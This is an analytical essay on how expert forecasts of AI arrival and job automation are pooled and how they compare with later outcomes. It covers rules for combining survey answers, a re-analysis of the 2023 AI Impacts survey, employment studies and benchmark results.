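The choice between a gamma and a log-normal curve affects the pooled date less than it affects individual medians. In the example, the gamma curve gives a 26 percent probability by 2116 and the log-normal curve gives 22 percent. Averaging the curves combines these probabilities, which are close, rather than the medians, which are 70 years apart.

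### Six ways to combine three people

To see how much the combining rule can matter, take three people whose curves have the simplest gamma shape, k = 1, with medians of 10, 20 and 200 years. For someone with a median of m years, the probability of arrival within t years is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

AI Impacts averages people's probabilities for each year. At 25.5 years, the three people's probabilities are 83, 59 and 8 percent. These average 50 percent, so the pooled median is about 25.5 years.

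We could instead take the middle probability in each year. The person with a median of 20 years is always in the middle here, so the pooled median is 20. Taking the median of the three individual medians also gives 20. The two methods always agree for an odd number of people, because the middle probability reaches 50 percent when more than half of the curves have reached it, which is also the middle person's 50 percent date. With an even number, the results can differ slightly because we average the two middle values.

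Different ways of averaging the answers give very different results. The arithmetic mean of 10, 20 and 200 years is about 77 years, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 34.

The last rule takes the geometric mean of the odds in each year, where the odds are p/(1 − p). For these three people, it gives about 28 years.

The table also shows what happens if the third person becomes more sceptical.

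| Combining rule | Third median is 200 years | Third median is 2,000 years | Third person says "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability in each year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Median of the individual medians | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of the curves | 25.5 | 28.6 | 29 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 28 | 43 | Never |
| Geometric mean of the medians | 34 | 74 | Never |
| Arithmetic mean of the medians | 77 | 677 | Never |

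### Arguments for and against each rule

Averaging the curves gives the probability you would have if you picked a respondent at random and adopted their view. Each respondent has only a limited effect on the result, because answers must fall between 0 and 100 percent. Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many noisy predictions has been fairly accurate in other settings, even when the individual predictions were not.

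The average barely changes when a forecaster goes from thinking an event unlikely to thinking it extremely unlikely. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1 and 10 percent average 5.5 percent. If the first forecaster becomes ten times more sceptical and answers 0.1 percent, the average only falls to 5.05 percent. The average also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. A pooled 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 could mean that everyone thinks it is unlikely, or that a tenth of researchers are sure of it and the rest have ruled it out.

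A sceptical minority can also delay the upper part of an averaged curve by centuries. In the example with "never", the average can't rise above 67 percent. With Adamczewski's code, the averaged FAOL curve reaches 50 percent in 2110 but doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843. The 2843 date isn't a reliable forecast, because it depends on how the fitted curves behave hundreds of years after the last year in the fixed-years question.

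Extreme answers don't distort the median, and it is easy to explain because half of the respondents are on each side of it. It also gives the same result whether we combine probabilities or dates, and Adamczewski chose it only for this convenience. Its weakness is that it ignores how far the answers are from it. If 51 people give a milestone a 5 percent chance by 2080 and 50 people give it 95 percent, the median is 5 percent. If one person then switches from 5 to 95 percent, the median jumps to 95 percent, while the average only moves from 49.6 to 50.4 percent.

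Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities of FAOL for 2080 and 2100 included one large cluster near zero and another near 100 percent, and he describes opinion as extremely polarised. Part of this apparent disagreement may come from the two question formats. The median fixed-probabilities answer gave FAOL a 90 percent chance within 100 years, while the gamma curve through the median fixed-years answers gives it less than 30 percent over the same period.

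The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of weight. For Adamczewski's two pairs of forecasts it gives 3.2 and 1.0 percent, so the extra scepticism in the second pair lowers the result considerably. This is an advantage if the people who say 0.1 percent have good reasons, but a disadvantage if they are overconfident. A single answer of exactly zero also makes the combined forecast zero, and many respondents gave that answer. The median fixed-years answer for FAOL within 10 years was zero.

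The rule works better for forecasts without such extremes. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a different set of forecasts, about artificial general intelligence, and combined them with the geometric mean of odds. This gave a 50 percent chance by 2043, which he called "pretty similar" to the forecasters' own summary.

One way to avoid the veto is to move every extreme probability to a limit, for example by treating anything below 1 percent as 1 percent. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the choice changed the results massively, so he rejected the method for headline figures. He also found that averaging the curves, as AI Impacts does, gives roughly the same result as taking the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10 and 90 percent. In effect, AI Impacts' method discounts probabilities outside that range, which is odd because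 the survey asks half of its respondents for the years in which they would be 10 and 90 percent confident.

Averaging dates is the easiest rule to reject because dates have no upper limit, so a few people's answers can determine the result. For example, the average for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 784,000 years. The geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme answers, but they can still distort it.

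A compromise is to drop the most extreme dates at both ends and average the rest. Grace and colleagues used these trimmed means to test whether opinion had changed between 2022 and 2023, though only for fixed-probabilities respondents. The trimmed mean moved 12.5 years closer for HLMI, almost the same as the pooled curve's 13 years, and 37.5 years closer for FAOL, compared with the pooled curve's 48. The finding that researchers' timelines shortened in 2023 therefore doesn't depend on averaging curves.

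Surveyors can also estimate a date from researchers' answers about past progress, without asking for a date directly. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI. But HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, so its date should depend on the slowest area, not the typical one. The projection also ignores acceleration, which most respondents said they had seen. The first problem makes the projection too early and the second makes it too late, so the agreement may be partly luck.

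### The re-analysis of the 2023 survey

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's re-analysis in December 2024. AI Impacts' announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, recommends it to anyone interested in how to collect and present expert estimates. The re-analysis came with new open-source code, which AI Impacts plans to use for later surveys. The old analysis required someone to run a collection of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order.

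Adamczewski fitted and combined the curves differently, and changed which questions counted towards the headline result. He also changed how the chart showed disagreement, but that doesn't affect the dates.

He changed the fitting by replacing squared error with log loss, trying other standard distributions such as the Weibull, and finally using flexible curves that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. None of these changes made much difference to the pooled curve. He suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits that he doesn't fully understand it. The fitted curves are public, but the method behind the flexible ones is proprietary, so other researchers can't check every step.

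He replaced the average with the median when combining the researchers' answers. In every case he examined, the median curve starts below the averaged curve and later rises above it. The median forecast is therefore narrower, with less chance of a very early or very late arrival.

His most debatable change was to merge HLMI and FAOL into one forecast. He pooled the answers to both questions and resampled the FAOL answers, which were fewer, so that each question had equal weight.

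| Version | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date in this table is six years earlier than the published 2116, although the listed method is the same.

The merged forecast differs from the other two in several ways, but we can roughly separate the effects. If Adamczewski had merged the questions and still averaged the answers, the result would lie halfway between the HLMI and FAOL curves. Those curves are near 30 and 10 percent in about 2037, so the merged average would reach 20 percent around then. Interpolating between the dates in the table gives about 67 and 35 percent in 2073, so the merged average would reach 50 percent around then. In 2110 the curves are at 80 and 50 percent, so the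 merged average would be 65 percent and would reach 80 percent much later.

Merging therefore seems to explain nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. In support of this, Adamczewski remarks that his method gives very similar 50 percent dates for HLMI and FAOL when he keeps them separate. The median rule mainly affects the ends of the forecast, moving the 20 percent date about a decade later and the 80 percent date much earlier. The curve-fitting method hardly affects any of the dates.

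Adamczewski's confidence in these changes doesn't match their importance. He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, moderate confidence in merging the questions, and very low confidence in using the median.

Adamczewski favours merging the two dates because he thinks readers will remember only one number, and will pick the one they like if researchers don't supply it. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports both, but uses only the HLMI date when it compares the survey with prediction markets. Adamczewski also argues that AI Impacts can't object to merging in principle, because it already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly.

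This comparison isn't quite fair, because the two formats ask about exactly the same event, while HLMI and FAOL have different definitions. Nobody knows why their dates are so far apart. If FAOL respondents were thinking of adoption, their answers don't belong in a forecast of what machines can do. If they gave later dates because they had considered difficult jobs, their answers may deserve more than half the weight. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to express this ignorance, but the 2073 date depends on it. It seems better to give both dates and explain the gap than to publish a date between them.

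Adamczewski's other recommendation is easier to accept. He suggests giving two points on the curve, such as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, instead of only the year when the probability reaches 50 percent. Readers can't mistake two points for a prediction that the milestone will arrive in a particular year.

### What the published intervals cover

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" uses two kinds of interval in its charts that are easy to confuse. In the chart that compares all the milestones, each bar runs from the year when the pooled curve reaches 25 percent to the year when it reaches 75 percent, which shows how uncertain the pooled forecast is. In the charts of HLMI and FAOL, the shaded band around the pooled curve is a 95 percent confidence interval, which shows how precisely the survey measured the average.

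The confidence interval comes from bootstrapping. A computer draws a new sample at random from the original respondents, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their curves, repeats this many times, and marks the range that contains 95 percent of the results. The interval shows how much the pooled curve might have changed if, by chance, different people from the same population had responded.

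With a sample this large, the 95 percent confidence band around the averaged HLMI curve has to be narrow. Probabilities lie between 0 and 100 percent, so their standard deviation can't be more than about 50 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the margin is at most 1.96 × 50/√1,714, or 2.4 points. Near 2047, the curve rises 1 to 2 points a year, so this margin corresponds to a couple of years in either direction.

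The respondents themselves are much further apart. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, a quarter of them gave less than a 1 percent chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. His charts shade the range for the middle half of respondents instead of the confidence interval. He didn't use a band for 95 percent of respondents because it would have covered almost the whole chart.

A narrower confidence interval also doesn't mean that researchers agree more. The interval for HLMI was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample. The number of people answering the question rose from 461 to 1,714, which would by itself roughly halve the interval's width.

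Every resample uses the same questions, type of curve and combining rule, and draws only on people who chose to reply, so the band leaves out the effects of all these. The effect of wording can be large, since the two question formats give HLMI dates 17 years apart, far more than a margin of a couple of years. AI Impacts could show the effect of the modelling choices by using the new code to repeat the analysis with different rules and publishing the range of dates.

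Even that range would leave out errors that the respondents share. If nearly all of them assumed that computing power would keep getting cheaper at its recent rate, and it didn't, their dates would be wrong in the same direction. Surveying ten times as many researchers would make the band about a third as wide without reducing that shared error. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the survey's forecasts as "rough estimates", but a thin band around a smooth curve can make them look more precise than that.

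## Checking the forecasts against events

Employment is only an indirect test of Frey and Osborne's estimates, because they estimated what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. Employment could hold steady even if the estimates were right, and it could fall for other reasons, such as customers wanting less of the product. Comparing occupations is a better test. If automation affects employment at all, employment should tend to grow more slowly in the occupations that are easiest to automate than in the rest.

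A forecast is easier to score when its milestone has a date. If researchers give AI an even chance of writing good school essays by 2026, somebody can mark its essays that year. One result is weak evidence of whether the probability was right, since events with even odds should fail to happen half the time. Fair scoring requires many forecasts, clear conditions and a judge.

### US employment from 2013 to 2018

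Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with the percentage change in employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. They tested only whether occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly, and whether the probabilities added anything to an older approach that sorts work into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Frey and Osborne had rejected that approach as out of date.

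| Predictors of employment growth | Difference in growth between probabilities of 1 and 0 | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of automation | −6.6 points (standard error 2.4) | 2.4 percent |
| Probability and routine/manual categories | −2.7 points (2.9) | 8.4 percent |
| Categories alone | | 8.2 percent |
| Probability and an index of routine tasks | −1.6 points (4.2) | 5.4 percent |
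| Index alone | | 5.3 percent |

On their own, the probabilities predict slower growth, and the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Most of the relationship disappears once the model includes the occupational categories, because the probabilities and the categories overlap heavily. Frey and Osborne put 81 percent of employment in routine cognitive work, such as office administration and sales, at high risk, but only 12 percent of employment in non-routine cognitive work. Routine cognitive occupations grew by about 1 percent over the five years, while the other three groups grew by 11 or 12 percent.

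Coelli and Borland's conclusion that the probabilities add no value for forecasting employment is a little too strong. With the categories included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about −8 to +3 points, which includes both zero and the original estimate of −6.6. The probabilities may contain some extra information that this test was too imprecise to detect. Starting the comparison in 2010 doesn't strengthen the case for this, though, because the estimate with the categories then becomes slightly positive.

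Occupations at high risk of automation still grew by about 7 percent, compared with 11 percent for the others. The number of personal care aides, a high-risk occupation, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million. Five years of growth fits poorly with Frey and Osborne's remark that such jobs might be automatable "relatively soon", though it does not refute a claim about feasibility.

One of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks, perception and manipulation, also has some support. Employment grew about 6 points less in the third of jobs that needed these abilities least than in the middle third. Their theory predicts this, although their automation probabilities imply the opposite. But employment also grew less in the third that needed these abilities most than in the middle third, although that difference was not statistically significant, so Coelli and Borland call the evidence inconclusive.

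Like the AUC, this kind of test can't show whether 47 percent was too high, because halving every probability would leave the p-value and the variation explained unchanged.

### Past automation instead of employment

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used an outcome closer to what the experts had rated. They tried to predict 1,505 expert reports of how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019, using pay, employment, two published measures of vulnerability to automation and 251 job features in O\*NET.

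Pay, employment and the two vulnerability measures together explained about 15 percent of the variation. The best 25 job features explained about 55 percent, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. Hanson's blog post *Automation* reports that the strongest predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. His later post *No Recent Automation Revolution* mentions another, the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both predictors describe traditional, mechanical automation.

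The comparison somewhat favours the 25 features, because Scholl and Hanson chose them from a long list for how well they predicted these reports, while other researchers had already designed the vulnerability measures to assess future automation. A measure of what machines will soon be able to do could be accurate and still fit the past badly. If cheap image recognition opens up a new kind of work, the jobs it affects should differ from those that conveyor belts changed.

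Scholl and Hanson also found no significant rise in average reported automation over the 20 years, and found that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. Hanson concedes that the experts' standards may have changed. Someone in 2019 might call a job slightly automated that someone in 1999 would have called highly automated, so a large increase would not show up in the reports. The data end before the current language models, so the finding that workers have "little to fear" is based on earlier technology.

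### Five indices in one country

The Australian study *The time-less threat of automation* shows how much such tests depend on the index used. It relates five indices to changes in employment between the 2011, 2016 and 2021 censuses in five parts of the economy.

| Index | Where it was significantly related to employment change |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Nowhere |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, high risk of automation | Finance and insurance |
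| Nedelkoska and Quintini, risk of significant change | Nowhere |
| An early AI index by Felten and colleagues | IT and professional services; finance and insurance |
| The task model of Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, as the Australian government applied it | Manufacturing; retail and wholesale; finance and insurance |

None of the indices was related to employment in public services. With 25 combinations and a 5 percent significance level, we would expect about one positive result by chance, so the six in the table are probably not all due to chance. The two best-performing indices measure what technology can do now, while the other three concern an unspecified future.

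Manufacturing lost a fifth of its jobs over the decade, yet the occupations with higher automation scores tended to gain workers, the opposite of what most readers would expect. Perhaps firms that invest in new technology also hire the people who work with it. Or the index may measure something else about those occupations, such as how much they use computers. A researcher who had tried only one index could have reported no relationship, or a relationship in finance alone, and would have had no reason to doubt that result.

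### Young workers since ChatGPT

As Brookings notes, several high-profile studies have since combined exposure or usage scores with recent employment data. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), was updated in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by their GPT-4 β scores from "GPTs are GPTs".

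Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the other three fifths it rose by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment index would be 110 instead of 89, which gives the headline shortfall of 19 percent. The same measure gave 15 percent in July 2025. Employers mainly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4 percent, against 6 percent overall.

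Critics offered other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other possibilities by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

| Also taken into account | Gap for ages 22 to 25 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −19 percent | 3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17 percent | 4 |
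| Working from home | −19 percent | 5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −6 percent | 8 |
| All three | −5 percent | 8 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept growing long after rates had peaked. Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation. When the model controls for it, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from −21 to +9 percent, so these data can neither confirm an effect of AI nor rule out one as large as the original estimate. In a longer-running sample of firms, the gap shrinks less, to 9 percent. Occupations exposed to AI mostly employ graduates, so the effects of AI and education are hard to separate. Graduates may be struggling for some unrelated reason, or AI may now be able to replace what their education taught them. A similar gap appears among jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI is a cause.

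The estimate here also depends on choices in the analysis. The main estimate in earlier versions, 13 percent and later 16 percent, adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. After the researchers improved their matching of occupation codes and filled in missing ones, similar adjustments give about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 10 percent for the next. They now lead with the simpler 19 percent, which they say "requires no modeling choices", although it still depends on an exposure index and on where they set the cutoff for exposed occupations.

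In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) stress that the patterns are descriptive and don't establish how much of them AI caused. They add that some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT and the employment gap for young workers is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

The result does hold for several other recent exposure indices. Another test used Anthropic's own data on what people use Claude for, as classified by Claude. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in use that replaces human work, but had no significant relationship with use that assists people. This pattern fits an effect of AI better than it fits a general slump in office jobs.

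Using an older index would probably give a different result. Software developers are among the largest occupations in ADP's most exposed fifth, but Frey and Osborne gave applications developers only a 0.042 probability of automation. Accountants, at 0.94, are near the top of both lists. The recent data therefore can't count as a success for automation forecasts in general, because earlier and later forecasters expected different occupations to suffer.

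Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI in the national survey that produces the US unemployment rate. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They also found no significant increase when they counted people who want a job but aren't looking for one, which adds nearly two percentage points to the rate.

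These findings can both be true. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect on a narrow age group. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, points to further studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK from 2022. So far there is fair evidence that something has reduced entry-level hiring in these occupations, and weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

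### The Austrian ratings a year before their deadline

The Austrian experts predicted whether machines would take over an occupation's typical tasks "to a significant degree" within 10 years. Their forecast periods end between December 2027 and January 2028. As of October 2026, about 14 months remain, so any verdict is provisional.

Four occupations are useful for checking the forecasts because the experts leaned strongly towards yes or no. The share of yes answers was 0.36 for software developers, 0.27 for journalists, 0.79 for lorry drivers and 0.90 for cashiers.

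Most of the experts now look wrong about software developers. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to about 72 percent in 2024 and 80.9 percent by the end of 2025, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies reported the two later scores themselves, and OpenAI has since said that the benchmark is no longer a good measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The small, well-described repairs it tests are also easier than most of what a developer does. Even so, writing and fixing code is a typical task for developers, and machines now do a lot of it.

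For journalists, the answer depends more on what "a significant degree" means. Language models can draft, summarise and translate an article, but they can't attend a trial or persuade a source to talk. The answer is heading towards yes if the phrase means much of the writing, but no if it means most of the job.

The evidence on lorry driving points the other way. A few companies say they run driverless lorries on fixed American routes, but people still drive nearly all lorries, in Austria as elsewhere. That is very unlikely to change within 14 months.

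Cashiers are the oddest case, because self-checkout was common before the survey. The customer scans the items, and the machine totals the bill and takes the payment. The machine has therefore taken over the cashier's tasks only if work that moves to the customer counts as automated.

We can score these ratings with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Suppose the outcome is yes for every occupation except lorry drivers on a loose reading, and no for all four on a strict reading that requires machines to do most of the job without help.

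| Forecast | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-shares | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Majority labels (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 for every occupation | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The yes-shares score better than the majority labels on both readings, but this is only weak evidence for the fractional model. Squared error penalises confident mistakes most, so the shares would beat the labels whenever the majority is often wrong. If the majority had been right about all four occupations, the labels would have scored zero, the best possible result. Four occupations out of 99 are also far too few to judge the experts, particularly as these four are interesting partly because of what has happened since. A proper test would score the whole list in early 2028, with judges who agree beforehand on what "a significant degree" means.

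### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

The surveys of machine-learning researchers include dozens of narrower milestones, and the expected dates for some of the 2016 milestones have passed. Each expected date is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast gave the milestone a 50 percent chance of being reached. The surveys describe each milestone but don't appoint anyone to decide when AI has reached it, so the evidence usually comes from the systems' developers.

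| Milestone | Expected in 2016 | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Slightly early: Pluribus beat professionals in 2019 | Unclear: Pluribus did not play a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | About 2022 | Early: AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019 | Late: AlphaStar read data from the game and did not beat the best players consistently |
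| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Already done: a laboratory robot folded towels in 2010 | Late: robots were still far too slow in 2022 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | About 2026 | About three years early | About three years early |

For the essay forecast, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes written answers. OpenAI ran that test itself, but teachers soon had plenty of independent experience with machine-written essays.

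Whether the StarCraft milestone counts as early or late depends on one clause in the question, "given a video of the screen". DeepMind built AlphaStar to be a strong player, not to meet the survey's conditions. Such mismatches will be common because developers rarely set out to settle somebody else's forecast. A loose reading of the conditions tends to make researchers look too cautious, while a strict reading tends to make them look too optimistic. The essay is a better example of a real surprise because both readings give the same result.

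Counting the milestones that have arrived so far would also be misleading. Suppose researchers surveyed in 2023 gave each of 40 milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance each year until it arrived. If their forecasts were perfect, about 19 percent of the milestones (1 − 2^(−0.3)), or seven or eight, should have arrived after three years. All of those would have arrived before their median dates, and none of the others could yet be late, so the researchers would look too cautious even though they were not. We would need clearly more than eight arrivals to show that they were too cautious.

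Other forecasting groups' records are easier to check because the groups decide in advance how to settle each question. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts' median year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030. The median for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, was 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts' was closer, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped a little. In 2026 the Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

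### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about 2025. The AI Digest had recruited them through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. The results therefore don't measure how accurate a typical researcher is.

| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
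|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55 percent | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, computer security | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2 percent | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
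| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4 percent | 2 percent | About 0.6 percent |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, given how much the scores moved. The early figures make some forecasts look more impressive than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running. The best FrontierMath score was already 24 percent by then, and some respondents knew this. Some respondents had also assumed companies would be reluctant to report high Cybench scores, since these would suggest that a model could help hackers.

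The forecasts were less accurate for events outside the benchmarks. Revenue was almost double the forecast. The starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected AI to alarm the public were also wrong.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so that question has no answer.

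People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that two people can forecast the same scores and one can still expect HLMI much later, because that person thinks benchmarks are a worse measure of progress towards it. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore does little to show whose HLMI date is right.

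### Whether the outcomes favour a modelling choice

The clearest errors are in forecasts for particular capabilities. The predicted dates were too late for writing essays, programming and competition mathematics, and too early for folding laundry and driving lorries. Most of the modelling choices can't correct both kinds of error. For example, the fixed-years form of a question gives later dates for all capabilities, which would have improved the laundry forecast but made the essay forecast worse.

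The employment studies do not settle the main disputes about job forecasts either. They test only how occupations rank, while the cut-off and the choice between a logit and a fractional model mainly affect how many workers are counted as high risk. The studies do give a reason to prefer indices built for the technology in question, because those using recent indices found a pattern among young workers that Frey and Osborne's ranking would largely have missed. That advantage is partly due to hindsight, since the researchers who rated exposure in 2023 had already seen what language models could do.

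Rules for combining researchers' dates are harder still to test, since HLMI can arrive only once. Suppose one rule gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and another gives 5 percent. If it arrives by then, the evidence favours the first rule by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 95 to 80, or only about 1.2 to 1. The narrower milestones allow a better comparison, because there are dozens of them and many can be checked within a few years. AI Impacts could apply each rule to all of them, have independent judges judge the outcomes, and publish the scores.

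## Using the forecasts in AI timelines

People use expert forecasts in AI timelines in three main ways. They quote a survey's median year as the timeline, treat some share of automatable tasks as the milestone, or put such a share into a model of AI progress or economic growth.

Quoting the median is the easiest way to use a forecast, but it discards the most information. The median gives only the year by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50 percent. Somebody deciding whether to start a long degree or build a power station needs the chance of HLMI within the period that the decision covers. For example, a reader who remembers only the 2047 median from the 2023 AI Impacts survey could overlook the roughly 30 percent chance of HLMI by 2037.

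### Asking when AI could do a given share of tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked about shares of tasks because partial automation is nearer and easier to picture than machines that can do everything. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm, and at HLAI, a group of meetings in Prague about human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers.

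They defined human tasks as all tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could feasibly do 21.5 percent of them already, and expected 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Respondents then gave the number of years until there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI could feasibly do various shares of these tasks. The table gives the median answers, counted from 2018.

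| Milestone | 10 percent likely | 50 percent likely | 90 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems together can do 50 percent of tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| AI systems together can do 90 percent | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| One broadly capable system can do 90 percent | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| AI systems together can do 99 percent | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| One broadly capable system can do 99 percent | 30 | 50 | 100 |

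The two kinds of question give slightly different dates. If the automatable share rises from 40 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2028, it should pass 50 percent in about 2025 or 2026, but in the table, the even chance for half of all tasks comes in 2028. This gap is small compared with the spread of individual estimates of the automatable share, which covered the whole possible range. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the answers have minimal value for quantitative forecasting. When experts disagree this much about what AI can do today, their forecasts partly reflect different ideas of what counts as automatable.

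The choice of conference also mattered. After adjusting for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at HLAI gave earlier dates and narrower ranges for every milestone. For a single system that can do 99 percent of tasks, the coefficient on the logarithm of the median date was −0.774. If the logarithm is natural, HLAI attendees put the milestone less than half as far away as the others did. The effect on the date for half of all tasks was smaller and not quite significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.061). People who choose to attend a meeting about human-level AI presumably tend to think it is close, so a survey with more of them would have produced an earlier timeline.

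### Turning a high-risk share into a date

A high-risk share, such as the 12 or 45 percent that Lorenz and colleagues estimated for Austria, does not include a date. To get a date from it, a forecaster has to add a starting year, a rate of change and a link from jobs to tasks.

The Austrian experts considered what machines would take over within ten years, so their answers could describe either the technology of 2018 or the technology they expected by the start of 2028. The timeline could therefore start in either year, and choosing 2028 delays every subsequent date by ten years.

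A single survey can't supply the rate of change. A forecaster could get it by asking similar people the same questions some years apart, by asking for dates directly, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did, or by measuring how fast AI's performance is improving.

Timelines usually concern what AI can do, while a high-risk share counts workers, so using the share in a timeline requires converting jobs to tasks. Suppose a job is at high risk when machines could do more than 70 percent of its tasks, and all jobs contain the same amount of work. If 45 percent of workers have such jobs, machines could do anything from about 32 percent of all tasks (0.45 × 0.7) to about 84 percent (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.7). If 12 percent of workers have such jobs, the range is about 8 to 74 percent. An economy with the lower high-risk share could therefore have more automatable work than one with the higher share. Most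 studies apply the cut-off to a predicted probability instead of a share of tasks, which makes the high-risk share an even weaker guide to how many tasks machines could do.

The following illustration, which is not a forecast, ignores that problem. It treats 12 and 45 percent as rival estimates of the share of tasks that machines could do in the same starting year, and assumes that the share then follows a logistic curve. On such a curve the odds, p/(1 − p), double at regular intervals. If d is the number of years per doubling, the time needed to get from a share p₀ to a share p₁ is

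t = d × log₂ [ (p₁/(1 − p₁)) / (p₀/(1 − p₀)) ]

The odds are 0.136 for a share of 12 percent and 0.818 for a share of 45 percent, a difference of a factor of six, or about 2.6 doublings. If the odds double every five years, starting from the lower share delays every later level by about 13 years.

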